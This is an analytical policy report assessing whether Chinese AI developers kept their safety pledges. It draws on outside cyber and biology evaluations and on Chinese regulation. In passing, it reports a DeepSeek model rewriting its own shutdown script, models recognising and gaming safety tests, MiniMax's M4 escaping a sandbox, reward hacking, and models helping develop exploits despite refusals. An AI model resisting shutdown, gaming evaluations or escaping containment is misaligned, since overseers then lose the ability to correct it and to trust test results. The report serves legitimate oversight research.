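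These examples cover three of the 22 signatories, and the first two come from an institute that wants the pledge to look successful. A company would break this commitment if it never ran penetration tests or had no emergency plan. As with Commitment II, a successful attack would not by itself show that a company had broken the commitment, because well-defended companies also get hacked.

Outsiders can check compliance with **Commitment V, on transparency,** by looking for a model's documentation. A company that releases a model without describing its abilities, suitable uses and limits has broken the commitment.

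The July 2025 disclosures partly fulfil the pledge, since the companies' promises included disclosing their safety measures. The four signatories that had not taken part have a weaker claim to have fulfilled it, although they may have published something of their own and the pledge sets no deadline. The larger problem is a lack of detail. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute still found major gaps in how Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed their risk assessments. The criticism is fair, but the pledge does not require companies to publish full assessments, so the gaps do not prove a breach.

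**Commitment VI**, on frontier research, includes a promise to study the risks of agents. DeepSeek's work on stopping agents from "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in training without properly doing the task, fits this promise. The agent safety commitments of February 2026 also fit it, but signing a new commitment is weak evidence that a company has kept an earlier one.

DeepSeek may also have come close to breaching Commitment VI, in which the companies promised to share their findings. It reportedly did not share its tests for self-replication and cyberattacks. It could have published a summary of what it tested and whether it found anything worrying, without any details that would help attackers.

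The newer wording on misuse would be even harder to enforce. A company that had accepted the 2025 framework would break it by doing no work on misuse, but almost any work would be enough to comply, because the text does not list the scenarios a company has to consider.

**Commitment VII** covers international cooperation. Ant Group joined CAICT, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the British Standards Institution in an initiative on the safety of open-source models, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI could cite their signatures on the Seoul commitments, though this would be awkward because they have not kept those commitments. Only a company that stayed away from every international discussion and shared nothing could confidently be said to have breached Commitment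 VII.

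## What do tests of the companies' models show?

Outside testers have found that the best Chinese open-weight models refuse many openly malicious requests but still help with skilled hacking work. The companies promised to test their models and take safety measures, and outsiders can see some of the results by testing the released models. These findings don't prove that any company broke a promise, because neither the Seoul commitments nor the domestic pledge sets a required refusal rate.

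### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is one of the most detailed tests of a Chinese signatory's model. Zhipu released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. By then people could already have copied the weights, so CAISI could use the results to warn users but not to affect the release.

CAISI used its own servers, so Zhipu could not see the questions or adjust the model during the tests. CAISI checked that it had set the model up correctly by reproducing the scores Zhipu had published for two public tests.

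CAISI also used some private tests of its own. If a public test's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model scores better than it should. The table gives percentage scores on four tests of ability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported software faults (public) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 |
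| Solving security puzzles (public) | 39 | 32 (estimate) | 48 | 71 |
| Turning known flaws into working attacks (public) | 21 | no result | 38 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. The wider gap suggests that public scores overstate GLM-5.2's ability, though the private test may simply be harder. Zhipu had placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

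CAISI combined many tests into one overall score using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half. On the scale in CAISI's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model that had an even chance of solving a task would solve it about ten times in eleven.

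This score put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it put the model about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals.

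CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, and the model refused none of them. The flaws were in the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser, and all already had fixes. Security teams do similar work to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that refused every such task would be less useful to defenders too. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request isn't openly malicious.

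Zhipu has not published a cyber threshold to compare these results with. The domestic pledge requires a company to test its models but does not require it to withhold those that do badly.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer still counted against the model. The result is a reason to worry about Zhipu's safeguards, but it does not show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon.

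GLM-5.2 did best on agent security, the test with the simulated office assistant. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American models.

Zhipu itself published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but no results on cyber ability, agent security or safeguards. That seems inconsistent with the Seoul promise to report publicly what models can and cannot do. Cyber ability is a strange omission for what was probably the most capable open-weight hacking model at the time, though a company could argue that a general description is enough.

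### Safeguards that stay on the server

Downloaded weights include the refusals a model learned in training, but not the filters on its developer's servers. In CAISI's safeguard tests, the American models ran with their server-side protections on, while the Chinese models ran without any. The results are therefore weak evidence about Zhipu's own online service, which CAISI did not test and which may be stricter. But the comparison is fair for someone who wants to misuse a model, since that person can choose between an American service with filters and Chinese weights without them.

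CAISI also left each model's trained refusals in place. It describes its results as a lower bound, since a user who removed the refusals would find the model easier to misuse.

Server-side protections can make a model appear much safer on its developer's website than on someone else's computer. In November 2026, Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so 12% of the time with the provider's filters active and 40% of the time without them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test concerned loss of control, not misuse.

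DeepSeek's risk policy, published about a week later, accounts for this by requiring separate approvals for online use and for releasing weights. It also refers to red-line categories from the second version of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, so DeepSeek drew on that framework, though the policy's three tiers work differently.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in July 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the testing as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but this did not stop the tests.

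### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because it was worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu worked with vetted security partners and published the model's scores on two cyber tests. This was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, for which Zhipu had published no such scores.

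The safeguards this process produced seem weak. The security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The model refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also judged the safeguards lax, though they published their findings for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

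These results make the delay a less convincing example of compliance with the domestic pledge, which calls for "appropriate safety measures" when a company open-sources a model. Zhipu knew GLM-5.3 was dangerous enough to hold back, so safeguards that stopped none of Irregular's tasks are hard to call "appropriate". Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model anyway, as Zhipu could argue in its defense, but that is a better reason to keep the weights private than to release them with weak refusals.

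### Does signing make a visible difference?

Moonshot signed neither text, so its models offer a rough comparison with those of the signatories. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. GLM-5.2, from a company that signed both texts, had not refused any exploit tasks either.

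Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2. Both were tested on a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

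The biology results offer slightly more support for the idea that signing matters. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, and Zhipu is the only developer among them that signed at Seoul. But this is one company's result on one test, and differences in the models' training could easily explain it.

### The testers' interests

CAISI is part of the US government, and the US is China's main rival in AI. American politicians use findings about Chinese models to argue for American ones. In its November report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid to remove from American networks. One group of the report's recommendations has the heading "Build the American Alternative".

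However, CAISI's report doesn't read like propaganda, because it also describes GLM-5.2 as resisting hijacking well and as probably the most capable open-weight model of its time. Anyone with enough computing power can also download the weights and repeat the public tests. The private tests are harder to check because their questions are kept secret so that they don't end up in training data.

Other testers with different interests have found similar problems. UK AISI estimated that the two Chinese models it tested were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, a smaller gap than the six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

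The most useful corroboration comes from CAICT, the Chinese body that drafted the pledge, which reported in November 2025 on fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It rated two of the models high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one concern was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. All three companies had signed the pledge almost a year earlier. The ratings do not show that any company skipped its tests, but they make it hard to dismiss worries about these models as American politics.

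All the testers also face the problem that models can recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so good results should be treated with caution. In a simulated cyberattack, however, it could behave worse than in real use, because it might be more willing to attack a target it believes is fictional.

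### Results the companies keep to themselves

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found results for only 31 (3.6%), nine of which had them available by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

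Seven of the nine developers, all but Moonshot and StepFun, had signed the domestic pledge. The count is a little unfair to the signatories because it starts more than three years before the pledge. The companies may also have tested many of the models privately, which the pledge allows. So the figure is strong evidence of poor transparency but weak evidence that the companies failed to test.

DeepSeek reportedly tested for self-replication and cyberattacks but did not publish the tests. Outsiders can test the same weights to learn what the model can do, as UK AISI did for cyber ability, but they cannot learn what DeepSeek knew when it decided to release the model, so they cannot judge whether the company acted responsibly on its own results. DeepSeek's new policy may not change this because, as Liu describes it, the company only has to keep an internal record of why a top-tier model was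 safe enough to release.

None of the British and American assessments described here focuses on a model from Alibaba, MiniMax or 01.AI. MiniMax did disclose alarming findings about its M4 model, including that it could escape from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Ma reports that the discovery led MiniMax to strengthen its defences. The findings need independent confirmation because disclosing them also advertises the model's power. Confirming them will be difficult because MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version, so outside testers may be examining a weaker model than the one MiniMax described.

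## What does the Chinese state require of these companies, and does it mean the same by safety?

Companies must assess and register most public AI services before offering them in mainland China. The binding rules mainly concern model output, such as political content, discrimination and false information. The Chinese state also warns in official guidance of weapons of mass destruction and of AI escaping human control, so it shares some of the worries behind the Seoul commitments. But this guidance is not binding, and no Chinese law requires a company to publish a safety framework.

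### The 2023 rules for public services

Seven Chinese central government agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the industry ministry, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an interface that other software can use.

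Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This wording very likely covers a chatbot that millions of people can ask about politics, even though it sounds narrow.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image. They must also prevent discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and make their models more accurate.

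Article 14 of the Measures comes closest to addressing severe misuse. It requires a provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activities to act against the customer and report the activity to the authorities. This presumably covers a company that notices someone asking its chatbot for help with a nerve agent. But the duty begins only once the company notices the misuse, and the Measures don't require it to test beforehand whether its model could help.

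Unlike the voluntary promises, the Measures have penalties. If no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

The Measures leave two gaps that matter for dangerous models. Article 2 exempts companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company could train a very dangerous model for its own use without being subject to the Measures. The Seoul commitments cover development as well as release. The Measures also don't mention downloadable weights. It is unclear whether a company that puts weights on an American website is providing a service to the Chinese public, although the Measures would cover a chatbot in China that runs on the same model.

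### The 31 risks

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), sets out the detailed requirements. Chinese regulators issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It is formally only a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports the filing and testing of public services, so a company that wants approval has a strong reason to follow it.

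The standard lists 31 risks in training data and in models' answers:

- eight are violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography and false information;
- nine are kinds of discrimination;
- five are commercial wrongs, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven are violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy;
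- two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control are not on the list. A few items could partly cover them, since instructions for a biological weapon would surely endanger national security and people's health. But a company can test for all 31 risks without asking its model any questions about pathogens.

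An appendix calls for a test bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated every month, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. It could write them about weapons and hacking, or add more questions about separatism.

The 2,000 questions come from an appendix marked "for reference", although people often describe them as a requirement. The main text does require at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks. That threshold may be workable for offensive remarks, but it is a poor one for catastrophes. A model could explain how to make a nerve agent every time someone asked and still reach 90% if such questions made up less than a tenth of the sample and its other answers passed.

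The standard also requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others. The appendix suggests testing it with 500 questions it should refuse and 500 it should not. The second set includes questions on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

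The drafters were probably thinking of politics, but a rule to answer everything that isn't obviously extreme could also push companies to answer hacking requests. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks that CAISI gave it, none of which was openly malicious, though there is no evidence that the rule influenced Zhipu.

Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier version, from February 2024, told providers to pay attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, and named self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The requirements and list of risks in the 2025 standard include nothing similar. TC260, the standards committee responsible for both texts, may have decided that the subject belonged in its broader guidance.

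### Weapons and loss of control in the official guidance

TC260 published that guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, in September 2024. It warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also says AI might one day copy itself, acquire resources and attempt "to seize control from humans". The framework recommends a register of AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, which is closer to a rule for frontier AI than anything in the Interim Measures.

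TC260 and China's computer emergency centre published version 2.0 a year later, under the guidance of the CAC. Official Chinese text had already named these dangers, but version 2.0 covers them in more detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its new material on open-weight models as the first authoritative discussion of their risks. The framework warns that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, and that terrorists could extract knowledge about weapons from AI systems. It recommends keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and giving people a way to stop a system in extreme situations.

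These ideas have serious support in China. China Daily (2025) reported that Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework's new principle on human control must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026. Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and about combining AI with biology.

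But the countermeasures are often vague. For flaws that spread from open-source models, Version 2.0 recommends that developers strengthen their assessment of them, an answer Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

In September 2025, TC260 also issued emergency guidelines on how providers should prepare for and respond to ten kinds of incident. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. They have been in force since January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*.

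| Text | Force | Main subjects | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Political content, discrimination, privacy, accuracy | None named; providers must report users' illegal activities |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but supports filing | The 31 risks | None named |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Binding | Network security, with general language on AI risk | General terms only |
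| Emergency guidelines, 2025 | Guidance | Ten kinds of security incident | AI-generated cyberattacks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and later | Guidance | Nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, including political content | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |

The texts that cover catastrophe most fully are also the easiest for companies to ignore. Guidance sometimes becomes firmer rules, but the first of these have mainly concerned content. Sheehan and Singer note that China finalised standards on labelling AI-generated material after TC260 planned how to implement the first framework. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 to labelling and sector-specific rules.

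Other new measures also deal mostly with everyday harms. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation that bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI companions. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions data leaks and made-up answers among the benchmark's targets.

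### Singer and Colville on the meaning of the pledge

Singer saw the domestic pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" among leading American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replied in July 2025 that Western observers were imagining much of this convergence. In Colville's view, the Chinese state puts the political security of the regime first, and the signatories knew this when they promised to make AI "safe".

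Colville's main evidence is the standard GB/T 45654-2025. Ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories contributed to it, so Colville infers that it probably reflects what "safety" means in the pledge.

Ten companies that signed the pledge are also listed as drafters of the standard, some through subsidiaries: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, DeepSeek, 360, China Mobile, MiniMax and 01.AI. China Telecom is not counted because its network security company helped draft the standard, but a different subsidiary signed the pledge. Zhipu, Tencent and ByteDance are not on the list of drafters.

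The count is not enough to prove Colville's point. A company may help draft a standard because it will have to follow it, whatever it thinks of the contents. The pledge itself doesn't mention core socialist values or political content. A security engineer in California would recognize the risks it names, such as data poisoning, leaked files and attacks on infrastructure. The pledge also came from the industry ministry's side of the government, while the standard serves the CAC's filing system.

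Colville also overstates how political the standard is. Colville writes that the standard's questions are not the usual ones about matters such as suicide or radicalisation, but its 31 risks include harm to mental health and the promotion of terrorism and extremism.

But familiar words in the standard, such as "terrorism", can have meanings that a Western reader would not expect. Colville found a set of sample questions partly written by a body that played a key role in drafting the standard. The set treats public artwork and academic research as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism", and advocacy of human rights as a potential threat to state power.

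Colville then asked some of the models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and a DeepSeek model named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, along with government-sponsored ones. GLM-4.5 replied to a question about Taiwan's democratisation that "there is no such thing".

The test used only a handful of questions, and how the models behave is weak evidence of what the pledge means. Zhipu's model gave the official line on Uyghur culture even in English, while in CAISI's tests a later Zhipu model readily helped to develop exploits. This is roughly what one would expect if companies must by law test for political content but have only promised voluntarily to test for hacking. The comparison is loose, since the exploit tasks also had legitimate uses.

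Singer's reading has a different weakness, because the pledge contains no threshold for stopping and doesn't mention weapons. That makes it better evidence of agreement on ordinary good practice than on catastrophic risk. TC260's framework would have supported Singer's case much better. It was already public when Colville wrote, but Colville's article doesn't discuss it.

The Chinese meaning of safety includes much of what Western developers mean and adds political control and national self-reliance. TC260 uses the same word, 安全, for keeping weapons knowledge away from terrorists and for controlling what citizens read. The 2024 version of its framework also counts foreign restrictions on chip and software exports among the risks to AI safety.

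The remaining disagreement is about priorities, and Colville has the stronger case. Singer has since accepted much of it. In their article, Singer and Sheehan write that control over politically sensitive content has been "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules, and that this is unlikely to change. They see the new attention to weapons and loss of control as an addition to that priority.

### How much weight does the ministry's backing carry?

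Chinese companies may take the domestic pledge more seriously than a promise to the British and South Korean governments. Singer argues that the industry ministry's backing gives the pledge particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely.

The ministry helped to issue the Interim Measures and shares responsibility for supervising generative AI under Article 16. A company that ignored the pledge would therefore disappoint one of its own regulators, which also influences standards and subsidies. Britain has no comparable power over a company in Beijing.

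But more weight doesn't necessarily mean stricter demands. A ministry whose main job is to promote industry could press every signatory to appoint a safety team without ever asking any of them to hold back a model.

A company might also see the pledge as advance notice of a law. Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations the AIIA made in 2019 and 2020, alongside its earlier pledge on self-discipline.

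The precedent is plausible but so far unproven. The order of events fits, but Singer doesn't compare the recommendations with the later rules or cite an official who connected them, and no independent study seems to have checked the link. The government may already have been planning to regulate algorithms, in which case the alliance moved first because a pledge is quicker to write. The companies would still have had a useful warning, but their pledge wouldn't have shaped the law. The CAC also led on AI rules in those years, so it would have had to adopt ideas from an alliance on the ministry's side of the government.

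TC260's technical document of February 2024 is a better-documented example of a text gaining force. According to a translator's note to GB/T 45654-2025, the standard's drafters worked from that document, which became a national standard in little more than a year. But the new requirements omit its passage on weapons and self-replication. If the domestic pledge develops in the same way, its promises on data and infrastructure could become firm rules without anyone adding the red lines it lacks.

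### Why have the Chinese signatories not published frameworks?

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI don't appear to have given a public reason for failing to publish the frameworks they promised at Seoul, so any explanation involves some guessing about their motives, even when it rests on well-documented facts.

The lack of a legal duty is documented. Chinese companies must keep records for the filing process, but these need not include a framework for severe risks. Some of their foreign competitors face more pressure:

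- Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which requires a safety framework. Those that don't sign the code must show equivalent compliance in another way.
- California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million.
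- New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The idea that such laws explain the difference between the companies is conjecture. Twelve signatories had published their frameworks by December 2025, before either American law took effect, so most must have had other reasons, though some may have anticipated the laws. The laws better explain why a large American developer would now find it hard to withdraw its framework. They might also apply to some Chinese companies. The AI Act covers foreign providers that offer their models in Europe, but Zhipu, with revenue of $105 million in 2025, may be too small to count as a large developer under California law.

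American sanctions are another possible reason. In January 2025, the month before the Seoul deadline, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the company. Whether this affected the framework is conjecture, but Zhipu may have lost interest in a Western-led process or worried that American officials would cite any dangerous capability it disclosed.

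But the sanctions didn't forbid Zhipu from publishing, and the company kept answering the Future of Life Institute's surveys afterwards. Sanctions on Zhipu also can't directly explain why MiniMax and 01.AI have published nothing.

Investors are an even weaker explanation for the missed deadline. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, about eleven months after the deadline, so the listing could not have caused the company to miss it. The idea that shareholders discouraged a framework is conjecture. They might dislike a public promise to stop developing a product, but they might also want to know how the company handles a risk that could ruin it. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 after the listing, so having shareholders did not stop it from accepting some commercial cost for safety.

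Zhipu and 01.AI have built much of their reputation on open-weight models. A strict threshold could prevent them from releasing their best models, since they couldn't rely on filters or monitoring once the weights were public. Their business model therefore conflicts with setting strict thresholds, but whether this put them off publishing any is conjecture.

DeepSeek has shown one way to deal with it. Its December 2026 policy says the company remains committed to open weights and treats the choice of release channel as the main question, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. Because its risk tiers depend on what rivals have already released, DeepSeek can keep releasing open weights as long as it isn't far ahead of those rivals. Zhipu could have written a similar policy. Meta and Nvidia also release open weights, and both have published frameworks.

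Another, more mundane reason may be that the domestic rules already keep safety staff busy. Besides the question banks, GB/T 45654-2025 suggests a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords, updated weekly. Zhipu reported only 20 to 30 technical safety staff in autumn 2025. A manager who had to choose would probably put the paperwork that keeps a chatbot on the market ahead of a document that no regulator had requested. This is also conjecture, but it doesn't assume that the companies are especially hostile to the Seoul commitments.

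The simplest explanation is that nobody with power over these companies has insisted that they publish. The Seoul text names no one to enforce the deadline, and five signatories from other countries also hadn't published a framework by December 2025. Reasons specific to China may have made publication less likely, but the same failure elsewhere suggests that companies could fail to publish without them.

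### A proposal to make frameworks compulsory

Zhang and colleagues propose that the Chinese government allow a company to register a generative AI service only if the company has adopted a frontier safety policy and its model has passed tests for dangerous capabilities.

The existing process would need two additions. Providers already keep documents on their training data, data labelling and plans for monitoring the service. They would add a policy that names several dangerous abilities that the current model lacks, and the safeguards each would trigger. Providers also already test for the 31 risks, and they would add tests for catastrophic ones, perhaps the set the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. The government could set the thresholds itself or let companies choose their own, as California does.

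The proposal fits the way China prepares for other disasters. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A safety policy would count as prevention, and regular tests for dangerous abilities would count as monitoring. Zhang and colleagues also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause. They write that voluntary promises may not last, and that this strengthens the case for binding rules.

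They concede that their system would still depend on companies auditing themselves honestly, and that official rules could become rigid. The system has two further problems. Registration applies only to services for the mainland public, so a company could still develop a dangerous model for its own use without a policy. Companies would also file their policies with the regulator and might never have to publish them. Zhipu could therefore comply fully with such a rule and still break the promise it made at Seoul.

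Keeping the frameworks secret would also lose one of the diplomatic benefits, because foreign governments would find it much easier to believe in frameworks they could read. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a LessWrong post about the proposal, argues that a law at least as strong as SB 53 would make China's appeals for international cooperation more credible. The post says American leaders currently have little reason to believe those appeals, because China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI.

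The gap on development may be easier to close. In November 2026 Chinese officials said they were preparing safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment, along with new legislation, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports list AI escaping human control among the concerns behind the standards but give no date for the standards.

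## What does signing up companies achieve when their government stays outside?

A company can promise to hold back a dangerous model without waiting for its government, and Zhipu did so in 2024. That gave outsiders a standard to judge Zhipu by, and committed a Chinese company to the strictest sentence in the Seoul text. But Zhipu cannot bind its Chinese rivals, and several clauses of the Seoul commitments only work well if home governments cooperate.

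### Shared wording

In January 2025, Singer argued for starting with companies. While the US and Chinese governments could agree on little, companies in both countries could provide "temporary scaffolding" for governing frontier AI, and governments could build something permanent later. In the meantime, supporters of this approach could hope for common wording, a public standard for judging companies, and working contacts.

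Common wording is the effect with the best evidence. The drafters of the domestic pledge clearly knew the international texts. Some technical methods have spread too. AI Frontiers reports that when the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for severe risks in 2025, it used Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute. Laboratories that use the same software can compare their results more easily.

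It's harder to show that Zhipu's signature had anything to do with this. Even if no Chinese company had signed, CAICT could have read the Seoul text and the Shanghai laboratory could have downloaded the software. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, yet its December 2026 policy is closer to the safety framework they call for than anything the three Chinese signatories have published.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that safety ideas may last longer when they spread through a country's own institutions than when they depend on rigid international frameworks. If so, good foreign texts are useful to China mainly because Chinese institutions can adapt them, and a company's signature matters less. Zhipu's signature on the Seoul commitments may still have reassured others in China that AI safety was a politically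 acceptable subject.

### A yardstick for three companies

Signing gives outsiders a promise to hold a company to. In October 2025, AI Frontiers stated that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. It could not have said the same of DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had never promised a safety framework. The commitments also gave the Future of Life Institute a reason to keep asking Zhipu about its framework until the company acknowledged that it had not published one.

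But having a standard to judge Zhipu by hasn't changed what the company does about its framework, and it may have made distrust worse. Anyone who thinks Chinese promises are worthless can now point to three broken ones. It would be unfair to cite those without mentioning that five companies from other countries had also failed to publish frameworks, but some people may do so.

### Few working contacts

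The Seoul text created no secretariat and no regular meeting of signatories, so it gave Zhipu's safety staff no particular occasion to meet their counterparts at Anthropic or Google. Singer and colleagues describe contacts between institutes instead. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, on red-teaming, and the British institute approached Chinese organisations.

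American sanctions make such contacts harder. The US added BAAI to its Entity List in March 2025, two months after adding Zhipu. A listing doesn't forbid conversations, but its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and AI Frontiers expects researchers to keep their distance.

Signing doesn't seem to have brought Zhipu into the main Western meetings either. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The other guests included several start-ups that the paper doesn't name, so a Chinese company could have been there, but it seems unlikely.

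### Three companies or twenty-two?

Many more Chinese companies have signed the domestic pledge than the Seoul commitments. Seventeen signed the pledge at first and CAICT later counted 22, while three have signed the Seoul commitments. Together, the two texts cover 39 companies, counting the three that signed both only once. When Singer did a similar count in January 2025, most developers of powerful generative models had signed at least one of the texts.

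All 22 Chinese companies promised to red-team their models, but only three promised to stop if they couldn't make a model safe enough. A foreign government worried that a Chinese model could help someone make biological weapons would get more from one reliable promise to stop than from 22 promises to red-team. It doesn't have a reliable promise to stop yet, because none of the three companies has published the thresholds that would define "safe enough".

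The domestic route has also made it easier for companies to go further. DeepSeek signed a fairly undemanding text in 2024 and published a tiered risk policy two years later. The pledge may not have caused this, but it gave DeepSeek a domestic commitment to cite, which a company that had refused a stricter text would have lacked.

### The home-government clauses applied to Zhipu

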